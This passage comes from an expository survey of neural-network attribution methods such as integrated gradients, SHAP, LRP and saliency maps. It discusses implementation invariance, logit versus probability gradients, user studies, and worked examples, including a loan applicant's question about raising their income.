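Sundararajan and colleagues hold that every attribution method must satisfy implementation invariance, which requires equal attributions for any two networks that compute the same function. They reason that attribution means assigning credit for the output to the input features, and this definition doesn't mention how the network computes the output. Their practical reason is that if a network has more parameters than it needs, different weights can produce the same function, and the weights it ends up with may depend on its random initialization. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) adds that without implementation invariance, an attribution may reflect unimportant details of the network's structure.

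This may seem to contradict the requirement that explanations depend on the weights. For example, a network could have two hidden units, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with outgoing weights of 4 and 1.

| Change | Function | Gradient at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | (5, 3) |
| Swap the units along with their outgoing weights | Same | (5, 3) |
| Swap only the outgoing weights | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 4·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | (5, −3) |

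Both swaps rearrange the weights, but only the second changes the function. Randomizing the weights almost always changes the function too, so a method can satisfy both demands, as the gradient does.

Some methods that pass relevance down through the layers break the axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues compare these two networks:

f(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

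They give the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients returns (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT's rule returns (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. In f, the input to the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, so the rule halves every contribution. In g, both rise from 0 to 1, and the contributions pass through unchanged. (Sundararajan and colleagues blame the chain rule, which they say fails for finite differences. The inequality they print is actually an equality, because the middle terms cancel. The trouble arises only when several variables feed into one step.)

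The problem persists in methods for transformers, the networks behind most language models. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines a version of LRP that splits relevance equally between two numbers that the network multiplies. For example, the product x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4) is 24. If the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), they are 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24 in both networks. The paper treats the discrepancy as a flaw, and it is hard to see what anyone could learn from unequal scores about a function in which the three inputs play the same role. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each input a score of 8.

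*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a more damaging rewrite. It starts with a network in which part of the image is disconnected from the score, and adds units whose contributions from that part cancel out. The network still computes the same function, but positive-only LRP moves nearly all the relevance to the disconnected part. If the connected part contributes 10 to the score and the new units contribute 90 and −90, LRP drops the −90 and gives nine tenths of the relevance to pixels that can't affect the score.

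Defenders of such methods accept the axiom of implementation invariance only from one point of view. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) calls it desirable "from a functional perspective", but says that these methods follow messages passing through the network, so the network's structure affects them by design. Its remedy is canonization, which rewrites a network into a standard form before explaining it, for example by merging a normalization layer into the adjacent convolution. Canonization removes only the differences that the standard form covers.

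For some tasks, the user wants to know about the network's structure. *Pruning by Explaining* (2019) uses LRP to choose which units to remove from a network. It lists the dependence on structure as an open problem, but pruning requires some dependence, since two networks with the same function can have different dispensable units. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) hypothesizes that ordinary training tends to produce several separate mechanisms for a concept where one would do. A researcher who wants to compare such a network with one that gives the same outputs using fewer mechanisms needs a method that violates the axiom. An attribution that depends only on the function also can't be used to choose between the rival circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in a single network.

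*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical or numerical steps that carry out the algorithm. An explanation of what a network computes should stay the same under any rewrite of the network that preserves its function. An explanation of its algorithm should stay the same when the units are reordered but change when the algorithm changes. At the level of individual steps, almost any change to the network should change the explanation. A record of the whole computation is always a complete explanation at that level, but it is rarely illuminating.

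Agreeing on the axiom wouldn't settle which method to use either. For f(x) = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while SHAP gives each feature one half. Both methods satisfy all the axioms of Sundararajan and colleagues, who call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey note that the axioms single out integrated gradients only after someone has fixed the class of methods and the path.

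### Logits or probabilities

"The output" of a classifier is ambiguous as well. The network first computes a raw score for each label, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Adebayo and colleagues computed their gradients from the logit of one label. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, prove that such a gradient can be changed almost arbitrarily without changing the probabilities. If we add the same function g(x) to every logit, the factor exp(g(x)) cancels in the softmax, but the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g.

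With two labels, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits:

| Network | "Bird" logit | "Dog" logit | Difference | Gradient of the "bird" logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3x₁ | x₁ | 2x₁ | (3, 0) |
| 5x₂ − 3x₁ added to both logits | 5x₂ | 5x₂ − 2x₁ | 2x₁ | (0, 5) |
| Only the "dog" logit altered | 3x₁ | 3x₁ + x₂ | −x₂ | (3, 0) |

In the second network, the explanation gives all the credit to a feature that has no effect on the probabilities. The third network poses a worse problem for anyone who wants to know what drives the probability of "bird", because feature 1 no longer affects that probability but the explanation is the same as for the original network. The strict argument for rejection therefore applies.

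*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19, a large image classifier. After an alteration that left the probabilities unchanged, heat maps computed from the logits repeatedly highlighted the upper left corner of the picture, while those computed from the probabilities did not change. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues for using probabilities because they are the output the designers intended, and logits are only an intermediate step.

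Probabilities also have the drawback that their gradients are tiny when a network is confident, so noise can obscure them. With two labels, the gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the logits. That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.001 when p is 0.999. Performance doesn't settle the choice between probabilities and logits. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), methods related to Grad-CAM did better with probabilities, while methods related to integrated gradients did better with logits.

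Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients but suggest that they carry information. We can read exp(fᵢ(x)) as a measure of how common the picture x is among pictures with label i, up to a constant. The logit gradient then shows which changes would make the picture more typical of that label, according to a model of pictures hidden inside the classifier. In their experiments on CIFAR-100 photographs, training that brought this hidden model closer to the real data produced gradients that were better at identifying unimportant pixels. These gradients were also better than an ordinary network's own gradients at predicting which pixels that network could do without. This suggests that gradient maps reflect what pictures of each label look like as well as how a particular network tells labels apart.

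### Models that agree on realistic data

Implementation invariance concerns networks that agree on every possible input. Two models can also agree on all realistic inputs and differ elsewhere. Suppose two features always have the same value in the data. The models f(x) = x₁ and f(x) = x₂ then give the same output for every real case. Whether they should get the same explanation is the subject of Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*

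SHAP needs values for the features that it hasn't yet switched to their values in the input. The interventional version draws them without regard to the known features. The observational version draws them from cases that match the known features. Take the model f(x) = x₁ at the input (1, 1), where each feature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

| Correlation between the features | Interventional | Observational |
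|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 0.8 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

In the observational version, feature 2 gets credit because knowing its value helps predict feature 1. With perfect correlation, the model f(x) = x₂ also gets an observational attribution of (0.5, 0.5), whereas its interventional attribution is (0, 1). Chen and colleagues trained a model on real data to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The observational version gave credit to body mass index, which the model didn't use.

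They argue that neither version is right in general. An applicant who is refused a loan needs to know about the bank's model, so the explanation should be true to the model. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares little which of several equally accurate models training produced, so the explanation should be true to the data.

To test the first claim, they trained a linear model on real loans and set each applicant's features to their average values in the order of their SHAP values. Following the interventional order reduced the predicted risk of default much faster. This had to happen because, in a linear model, a feature's interventional value is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the prediction changes when the feature is set to its average.

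The gene experiment is better evidence. It used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes than the interventional one. Chen and colleagues got a similar benefit by keeping the interventional version but replacing the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. The elastic net took seconds to fit, whereas the observational calculation took six hours. A task's requirements therefore apply to the model and the explanation method together, and a user can sometimes meet them by changing the model.

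The distinction also matters for fairness, because a lender may exclude a sensitive feature from its model but use others that correlate with it. The interventional version assigns zero attribution to the excluded feature, while the observational version can reveal the model's indirect dependence on it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still presents the two versions as a choice and compares them on four prediction tasks with US census data.

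### What readers infer

The previous examples assume that the user's question determines which invariances a task requires, but people also use explanations to answer questions the explanations were never meant to address. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied this with a network that scores applications for a higher credit limit. They interviewed nine people without training in machine learning and showed them three kinds of explanation for one applicant: SHAP values, a counterfactual, and curves showing how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed fixed.

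The participants mostly understood what an explanation showed. When they needed something it didn't show, they made up a rule for inferring it. All nine judged a feature's importance from the slope or shape of its curve. Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important for the original score. Four took a negative SHAP value as a sign that the applicant should raise that feature, an inference that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem rules out. Showing all three explanations side by side didn't reliably help, because people tended to stick with one and use the others to confirm it.

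Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online, showing each person either SHAP values or curves. Each answered ten questions, six of which the explanation couldn't answer, and could always choose "cannot tell from this explanation". People given only a short note on what the explanation shows chose that option for 28.7% of the unanswerable questions about SHAP values and 16.4% of those about curves. Other participants first practised with a chatbot that pointed out unsupported inferences and offered a more suitable explanation. They then took the test without the chatbot and chose that option for 65.7% of the unanswerable questions about SHAP values and 60.6% of those about curves.

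A designer who lists only the intended uses of an explanation will therefore underestimate what it has to depend on. If a bank sends SHAP values to refused applicants and many of them read the plus and minus signs as advice, the explanation needs to depend on the local slope, whatever the bank meant it to show. The bank could try to prevent that reading, but it might not fully succeed, since even after practice with the chatbot, people missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

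### How much change is enough?

No finite list of tests covers all the changes that might matter. Adebayo and colleagues concentrated on random weights and shuffled labels, and said that many other transformations deserve study, such as the input shifts Kindermans and colleagues had tried. Infinitely many changes preserve a network's function. In a ReLU network, for example, we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the function.

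Researchers also haven't agreed on how much an explanation has to change. For the wrong labels, the 2020 paper counted SSIM values from 0.73 upwards as similar. Jeanneret and colleagues accepted correlations just below 0.5 as a pass, while *FedXCrop* treated a final value of 0.26 as a partial failure. These numbers don't establish a common standard because the measures, networks and stages of randomization differ.

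A common threshold would be hard to defend anyway, because the size of a change doesn't determine whether it affects the answer. If an attribution has 20 scores of equal size and one of them changes sign, the cosine similarity is still 0.9, but an applicant who wants to know whether to raise that feature gets the opposite advice. A large change can also be noise, as Binder and colleagues showed.

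Practitioners have little to guide them. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners about a recent project and analysed the answers of the 34 who had used methods that explain a model after training. The sample is small, 24 of the 34 worked in academia, and people who find explanations useful may have been more willing to respond. Respondents could choose more than one answer:

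| Question | Answers from the 34 respondents |
|---|---|
| What were the explanations for? | Understanding patterns in data (20), increasing trust (20), debugging and improving the model (18), complying with regulations (3) |
| Why this method? | Easy to use or well documented (18), popular (16), backed by rigorous research (10) |
| How did you check that the explanations were correct? | Comparison with expert knowledge (15), sanity checks suited to the problem (13), a quantitative measure (12), a user study (4) |

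Eight did not check, and 15 said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. The most common check, comparison with expert knowledge, can't detect a harmful invariance. For example, an edge map that outlines a tumour will look right to a radiologist whether or not the model used the tumour. Still, 26 of the 34 said the explanations had helped moderately or significantly.

Researchers rarely define the goal of an explanation either. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 papers on explaining or interpreting models from three major conferences. About 56% claimed to test whether explanations are faithful to the model, but only 11% formally defined what the explanations should achieve.

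### Six changes and four questions

The table applies the condition from the formal argument to four questions. "Must change" means the transformation normally alters the answer, and "must not change" means the answer stays the same.

| Transformation | What should the applicant change to get the loan? | Does the image classifier rely on the background? | Which algorithm does the network use? | Which genes go with the disease in the data? |
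|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Must change | Must change | Must change | Depends |
| Shuffled training labels, then retraining | Must change | Depends | Must change | Must change |
| Hidden units reordered | Must not change | Must not change | Depends | Must not change |
| Different algorithm, same function | Must not change | Must not change | Must change | Must not change |
| Same function added to all logits | Must not change | Must not change | Depends | Must not change |
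| Same outputs on realistic data, different elsewhere | Depends | Must change | Must change | Must not change |

Randomizing the weights doesn't alter the data, so the correct answer about the genes stays the same. But a biologist using a model to study the data would never use an untrained one. If M contains only accurate models, the comparison with random weights is irrelevant. If M includes untrained models, no method that relies on the model can give the right answer for all of them.

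A classifier trained on shuffled labels has to memorize its pictures and may recognize them by their backgrounds. The answer to whether the classifier relies on the background could then be yes both before and after the shuffling, though for different reasons.

Whether reordering the units matters to someone who studies the algorithm depends on how specific the explanation is. "The network compares the first two inputs" should stay the same under any reordering, but in "Unit 7 compares the first two inputs," the unit number should change to match the new order, a property called equivariance. Similarly, the function added to the logits belongs in an account of everything the network does, because the network has to compute it somewhere, but not in an account of how the network arrives at its probabilities.

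The last row is contested for loans because the answer depends on what the applicant can do. If everyone in the data with a high income also has large savings, the model's response to a high income with no savings is irrelevant to an applicant whose savings would rise with their income, but it matters to one who gets a raise and has to apply the next day. The question about the background is less ambiguous. If every bird in the data has sky behind it, a classifier that uses the sky and one that uses the bird can agree on all of those pictures, and the user wants to know which one they have.

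### Requirements for every task

Some researchers hold that certain requirements apply to every task. Sundararajan and colleagues say this of implementation invariance, but the column on algorithms is a counterexample. Dependence on the model is a stronger candidate for a universal requirement. An explanation that would be the same for any model seems to explain nothing about the model in question, and Adebayo and colleagues note that people don't usually regard edge detection as an explanation method, because it involves no model. Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly call faithfulness to the model "typically necessary".

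In its weakest form, this requirement excludes very little, since every method that Hedström and colleagues tested meets it. Excluding a method such as guided backpropagation takes a stronger requirement, that the method be sensitive to the later layers in particular. Unlike the weakest form, this requirement doesn't apply to every task. For example, finding which pixels are connected to a unit doesn't require sensitivity to the later layers.

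Moshkovitz and colleagues allow an exception in a footnote for users who only want to know whether to rely on a particular output. Suppose a language model outputs that 91 is not prime and adds that 7 × 13 = 91. A reader can check the multiplication and accept the answer even if the model reached it another way, because the multiplication justifies the answer without explaining the model. If the reader wants to know whether the model can recognize other numbers that are not prime, a correct multiplication for 91 is not enough, and an explanation has to depend on what the model has learned.

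## How can a task's requirements be worked out?

Someone who starts with a precise question can fairly quickly list the changes an explanation must respond to. It is harder to turn a task like "debugging" or "explaining a loan decision" into such a question. Researchers have tried to do this by defining tasks formally, asking people what they want to know, and building models whose correct explanation they know in advance.

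### A formal definition of a task

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines a task by three choices:

- a distribution μ of queries, which are questions about the network with definite answers, such as "What would the network output if this unit were 1?"
- a class of allowed explanations, such as all circuits or all linear probes, each of which gives its own answer to every query
- an error measure D, which compares an explanation's answer with the true one

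The risk of an explanation e is its average error:

L(e) = average over queries q from μ of D(true answer to q, e's answer to q)

If even the lowest risk is high, no allowed explanation describes the network well. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest risk, ignoring differences the researcher declared harmless beforehand.

Some familiar scores fit this definition. For example, interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L when each query is about the network's output after a swap of activations, and the allowed explanations are alignment maps. Researchers who report such a score have already chosen a task, though they usually don't state it.

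A task's invariances can be worked out from its distribution of queries, μ. An explanation may ignore a change to the network unless the change alters the answer to a query that μ can produce.

Identifiability is a further requirement, which a task can fail to meet for the earlier network that copies its input X to two redundant units, A and B. Suppose the only queries are for the output at each input, and a circuit's answer is what the network outputs when every unit outside the circuit is set to 0. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} then all have zero risk. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out only {A, B}, and no preference that treats A and B alike can choose between {A} and {B}.

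Narrowing the task by dropping queries can't break the tie, because an explanation that answers every query on a list correctly also answers every query on a shorter version of the list. The tied explanations stay tied, and others may tie with them. If we ask only about X = 0, for instance, even the empty circuit is right, because it always outputs 0. Adding queries can break the tie. As the earlier example showed, asking what the network outputs after someone sets A or B to 1 leaves only {A, B}.

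The proof assumes that some allowed explanation answers every query perfectly. Otherwise, narrowing the set of queries can break a tie. If one explanation errs only on the first of two queries and another errs equally badly only on the second, they tie. Dropping the second query makes the second explanation the sole winner, but only because its error no longer counts.

Identifiability requires the answers to determine the explanation, which is the converse of the condition for a correct rule, that the explanation determine the answer. Someone who only wants to predict the network's output can use any of the three tied circuits. The tie causes trouble when a reader infers more than the queries cover. For example, a reader who sees only {A} might conclude that disabling A would break the network, when in fact B would take over. The queries should therefore cover whatever readers are likely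 to infer.

The definition doesn't specify the queries. *The Dead Salmons* acknowledges that no choice of task is correct for every purpose, and that researchers could pick one that favours the explanation they prefer. It asks only that they report the choice. It also excludes exploratory work and studies of what people understand.

### Explanations as statistics

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, start from the method instead of the task. They describe an explanation method as a statistic of a function. It takes a model, a distribution of data and an input, and returns a few numbers, much as the mean reduces a data set to one number. Statistics also have invariances. The data sets (3, 3, 3) and (0, 3, 6) have the same mean, which isn't considered a flaw in the mean but does make it unsuitable for measuring spread.

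For Bordt and colleagues, a statistic has an interpretation if it formalizes an intuitive concept and the relationship between the two is clear. Nobody can prove that a statistic does this, because the intuitive concept isn't part of any formal theory, but they describe two ways to argue for it. One is to show that independent attempts to formalize the concept are equivalent, as happened with several definitions of what a machine can compute. The other is to list the properties that any formalization should have and prove that only one candidate has them all.

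By this standard, counterfactual explanations have an interpretation because they show what would need to change about a single input to get a different prediction. Bordt and colleagues think attribution methods generally lack one. These methods are all meant to show which features are important, but their results differ so much that they can't all formalize the same concept.

That is a good argument against the word "important", but too strong a criticism of some of the methods. The gradient has a clear meaning as a rate of change, and the investor in the first example could use the gradient for one decision and gradient times input for another. The axioms behind integrated gradients are an attempt at the second kind of argument, but SHAP satisfies them too.

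A clear interpretation also doesn't prevent misreading. Scientists often take a p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true, although its correct meaning has been settled for decades. Bordt and colleagues conclude that using explanations takes some expertise, as using statistics does. It is reasonable to expect that of a data scientist, but a bank can't expect it of every applicant it turns down.

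### Asking the people concerned

Software engineers have long collected requirements from users. *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues, 2027; preprint November 2026) applies one of their tools, the use case table, to explanations. The table lists the steps a user and a program take to reach a goal. Thirteen employees of a German grid company read twelve such tables, six for a program that designs electrical grids and six for Microsoft Teams. At each step, they could note anything they wanted explained.

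They reported 153 needs in sessions of 40 to 50 minutes, about twelve per person. The grid program, which was new to the company, accounted for 105 of them. Two researchers independently sorted the notes into broad categories, such as how the system behaves (67 needs) and how to operate it (52). The researchers agreed in 76% of cases, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.72.

This agreement, which Burgath and colleagues take as a sign that the needs were fairly unambiguous, shows that readers could tell what a note was about. That is much weaker than showing that the needs were testable. Two people could agree that "How does the program choose a cable?" concerns the system's behaviour and still disagree about what a correct answer would contain. The tables are better suited to collecting candidate questions, and they can be used before the software exists.

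Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, offer a vocabulary for sorting such questions. Their scheme has three dimensions:

| Dimension | Less demanding | More demanding |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Post-hoc rationalisation: fits the decisions but comes from outside the process that made them | Introspective: comes from the decision process itself |
| Depth | Attribute: how the model used the features | Model: also how the model arose from its training data |
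| Scope | Justification: a specific decision or group of decisions | Teaching: how the system behaves more generally |

Some of these choices rule out certain invariances. An introspective explanation has to change when the decision process changes, even if every output stays the same, so it can't satisfy implementation invariance. An explanation with Model depth has to respond to the training data. Sheh and Monteath also separate explanations that identify the attributes a model used from those that describe how it used them. Absolute scores may be enough to identify the attributes, but describing how the model used them requires at least the sign of each score.

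The paper then matches its scheme to applications. A service robot that has surprised its owner can give any plausible account that fits its behaviour. An accident investigation or a check of legal compliance needs an introspective explanation with Model depth. (The paper swaps the names of Depth and Scope in this passage.) The paper supports these assignments with argument, not user data. It cites nothing later than 2018 and leaves developing metrics to future work. Its categories are also broad enough to hide differences that matter. "Would a higher income have helped me?" and "Would it have been enough?" are both about how the model used an attribute in one decision, but they require different explanations.

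State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues studied a more specific task in *The explanation dialogues* (2025). The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions, and its preamble mentions a right to an explanation. The researchers asked legal experts to imagine advising a bank whose model, a random forest trained on real German credit data, had refused a customer. They contacted about thirty experts, received nine valid questionnaires and held six interviews.

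Every expert saw SHAP values averaged over many customers. Each also saw two of three explanations of the single decision: SHAP values for the customer, counterfactuals from the program DiCE, and a pair of rules from the program LORE. One rule explained the refusal, and the other would have led to approval.

The experts didn't find any method clearly compliant. They judged the explanations largely by what a customer could do with them:

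| Explanation | Would it help the customer contest the decision? | Would it help check that the decision was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged SHAP values | No | No |
| SHAP values for the customer | Evenly divided | No |
| DiCE | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | Doubtful | Divided |

Only four experts saw LORE and six saw DiCE, so their reasons are more informative than the counts. One expert pointed out that a customer could use the DiCE explanation to check whether the bank had entered their data correctly. Another couldn't see how it would help anyone assess discrimination. These uses have different requirements. An explanation can reveal a data error only if it depends on the recorded data. It can reveal discrimination by nationality only if it differs between a model whose decisions depend on nationality and one whose decisions don't. The second requirement is nearly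 precise enough to test, but the experts didn't state it in this form, and someone would still have to decide whether dependence through a correlated feature, such as a postcode, counts.

*Saliency Cards* (Boggust, 2022) found that users choose methods for poor reasons such as popularity, and proposed a standard card for each method. A card documents how the method works, how its maps respond to the model and data, and how people perceive them. In nine interviews with users, including radiologists and computational biologists, the cards gave people a vocabulary for discussing methods and made their choices more systematic. A card could list a method's known invariances, but readers would already have to know which ones matter for their task.

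None of these four projects produced a requirement that someone could test as it stands. All four lacked a rule that gives the correct answer for each model the user might have. The legal experts came closest, probably because State and colleagues had given them a particular customer and a particular decision.

### Planting the answer

Experimenters can avoid this problem by building a model for which they know the answer. In their 2020 debugging tests, Adebayo and colleagues planted a bug that made a network rely on the backgrounds of its bird and dog pictures, so a good map should highlight the background. But they stated this requirement in two ways. The version described earlier compares a method's map with its own map for the background alone. The other compares the method's map with an ideal map that gives all the relevance to the background.

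| Method | SSIM with its own map of the background | SSIM with the ideal map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad with squared scores | 0.89 | 0.063 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 | 0.075 |

VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the input, scored highest of the 15 methods in the first comparison and second lowest in the other. Adebayo and colleagues report similar evidence from both, which isn't true of the last two rows. Squaring probably lets a few large scores dominate a map, so it looks nothing like an evenly lit background. So even with a planted bug, someone has to decide what the right answer looks like as a picture.

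Another bug they tested was an input unlike the training data. They took pictures of clothes from Fashion MNIST and compared the maps from a network trained on clothes with those from networks trained on other images. For the gradient, the SSIM with the clothes network's maps was 0.70 for the network trained on digits, 0.70 for the one trained on birds and dogs, and 0.57 for the one trained on ImageNet, although the rank correlation was close to zero each time. A person could easily overlook the difference, and someone with only the wrong network would have no second map to compare. In the user study, people did reject a network that was given unfamiliar dog breeds, but because its predictions were wrong.

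In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) also controlled how a network combines several pieces of evidence. Their simulation, SMERF, uses black 64-by-64-pixel pictures with up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. They labelled the pictures by a rule, trained a convolutional network on them, and checked with new pictures of every type that the network followed the rule.

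Two of the seven rules were simple, such as "1 if the large box is present". The other five were complex, such as "1 if both boxes are present", or a rule under which the label depends on the large box when the small box is present and on the letter when it isn't. A method succeeded on a type of picture if more than half of its total score fell on the relevant objects.

For the simple rules, most methods met this threshold on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet didn't. For the complex rules, integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT narrowly met it on average, but no method succeeded on every type of picture, except a version of LRP on a single rule. Scores fell as more objects appeared, even when the extra objects were irrelevant. AlexNet and VGG-16 gave similar results.

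The design favours some methods, however. Gradient times input and its relatives give black pixels a score of zero, so none of their total goes to the background. The large box also has 100 pixels and the small one only 16, so when only the two boxes are present, a method that spread its score evenly over white pixels would put 86% on the large box. It would pass the test for the large-box rule without using any information about the network. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst results were far below the threshold, even for the simple rules. They attribute this to noise from the background, but it probably also mattered that background pixels no longer scored zero automatically.

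A stronger result doesn't depend on the threshold. For the same picture, integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object whichever rule the network followed. This experiment illustrates the argument for rejecting the method, because a viewer could not have worked out the rule from maps that looked so alike.

The simulation also leaves open which maps count as correct. Under the rule "1 if both boxes are present", a picture with one box gets the label 0 because the other box is missing. Kim and colleagues decided that a correct map should highlight neither the object nor the letter in such a picture. This is sensible for a method that can only score what is in the picture, but the user doesn't learn from the map that a box is missing.

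Others have built tests with known answers from more realistic images. Kim and colleagues describe a parallel project by Zhou and colleagues that manipulates images so that the effect of one artificial feature is known, and the 2024 backdoor benchmark mentioned earlier also relies on a planted feature. Because the experimenter knows where to look, success in these tests shows only that a method can confirm a suspicion, which is easier than discovering an unexpected problem.

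### Asking the model directly

A question precise enough for a simulation is often precise enough to put to the model itself, without any explanation method. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output depends on a feature within a distance δ of its present value. The user can evaluate the model at n random values in that range and report a dependence if the output ever changes. If the model ignores the feature, there can be no false alarm. If the output changes by at least ε somewhere in the range, and the model's slope never exceeds L, the probability of detecting the change is

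1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each evaluation has a 40% chance of finding the change, so five evaluations have a 92% chance. The number of evaluations needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, such as ten pixels where a watermark appears, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that finding the change more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 evaluations.

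Direct querying works because it evaluates the model at the inputs the question is about. Its guarantee also requires a limit on the model's slope, but that limit doesn't explain its advantage over attribution, because the impossibility theorem for SHAP and integrated gradients still holds when the user knows such a limit.

The same consideration explains a result from their experiments on eight data sets. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the outputs near the input) also depend only on the model's behaviour near the input. On some of the tabular data sets, these three methods did much better than guessing, while SHAP and integrated gradients did not. On the image data sets, all the methods were close to guessing.

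To query a model directly, a developer needs access to it and a question. A developer who doesn't yet know what might be wrong has no question, but a saliency map may suggest one. The developer can then check the suggestion by changing the input and running the model again.

### A loan applicant's question

Suppose a bank refuses someone who earns $40,000 a year and has $10,000 in savings. The bank's model computes a score, and the bank lends if the score is at least zero. The applicant asks what to change. That question has no definite answer until it is made more precise, for example as "If I earned $10,000 more and everything else stayed the same, would my score rise?"

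Let x₁ be income and x₂ savings, both in units of $10,000. The applicant is at (4, 1), and the raise would move them to (5, 1), so the answer for a model f is yes if f(5, 1) is greater than f(4, 1). (Bilodeau and colleagues use a slightly different definition, which compares the average output over a range above the present value with the average over a range below it.)

The next step is to collect pairs of models. The reference is x₁ + x₂ − 6, for which the answer is yes. If a change to the reference turns the answer into no, the explanation has to change too, and if the answer is still yes, the explanation should stay the same. All the models in the table give the applicant a score of −1, so the score doesn't distinguish them. Integrated gradients uses a baseline of (0, 0).

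| Effect of income on the score | Model | Score after the raise | Explanation should be | Absolute gradient | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always raises it (reference) | x₁ + x₂ − 6 | 0 | – | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Always lowers it | 2 − x₁ + x₂ | −2 | Different | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−4, 1) |
| Raises it up to $20,000, then lowers it | 3x₁ − 4·ReLU(x₁ − 2) + x₂ − 6 | −2 | Different | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (4, 1) |
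| Raises it up to $45,000, then lowers it | x₁ − 3·ReLU(x₁ − 4.5) + x₂ − 6 | −1.5 | Different | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Lowers it up to $20,000, then raises it | 2·ReLU(x₁ − 2) − x₁ + x₂ − 2 | 0 | Same | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Always raises it, but the bank records income as the difference from $50,000 | x₁ + x₂ − 1, with x₁ = −1 | 0 | Same | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |

Each row below the reference is a test. The absolute gradient fails every test that requires a difference, so the applicant can't use it to answer this question.

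The signed gradient fails only for the model that turns at $45,000, because the slope at $40,000 contains no information about a bend further up. If the applicant had asked about a raise of $4,000, the answer for that model would have been yes, and the gradient would have passed every test in the table.

Integrated gradients misses both bends. Its scores also change in the two cases where they shouldn't, and this is harmful because an applicant who saw a score of 0 or −1 for income would probably not seek a raise, although the raise would secure the loan in both cases. The last failure disappears if the bank moves the baseline to −5 along with the encoding. This step is easy to forget because analysts routinely rescale features to average zero. Bilodeau and colleagues rescaled features this way in their experiments, and a baseline of zero generally gave worse results than a baseline of each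 feature's lowest value.

Evaluating the model at (4, 1) and (5, 1) gives the right answer in every row, so the bank doesn't need an attribution for this version of the question.

Tests like these show what can go wrong, but not how often. To find out how often, the bank would have to run the comparison on networks trained with real data. Bilodeau and colleagues did this with data on credit approvals and other data. They trained ten networks and took 20 cases. For each numerical feature, they made 20 copies of each case and moved the feature up or down by as much as 10% of its range to find the correct direction. A bank could do the same with its own model and applicants.

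### What the tests leave to judgement

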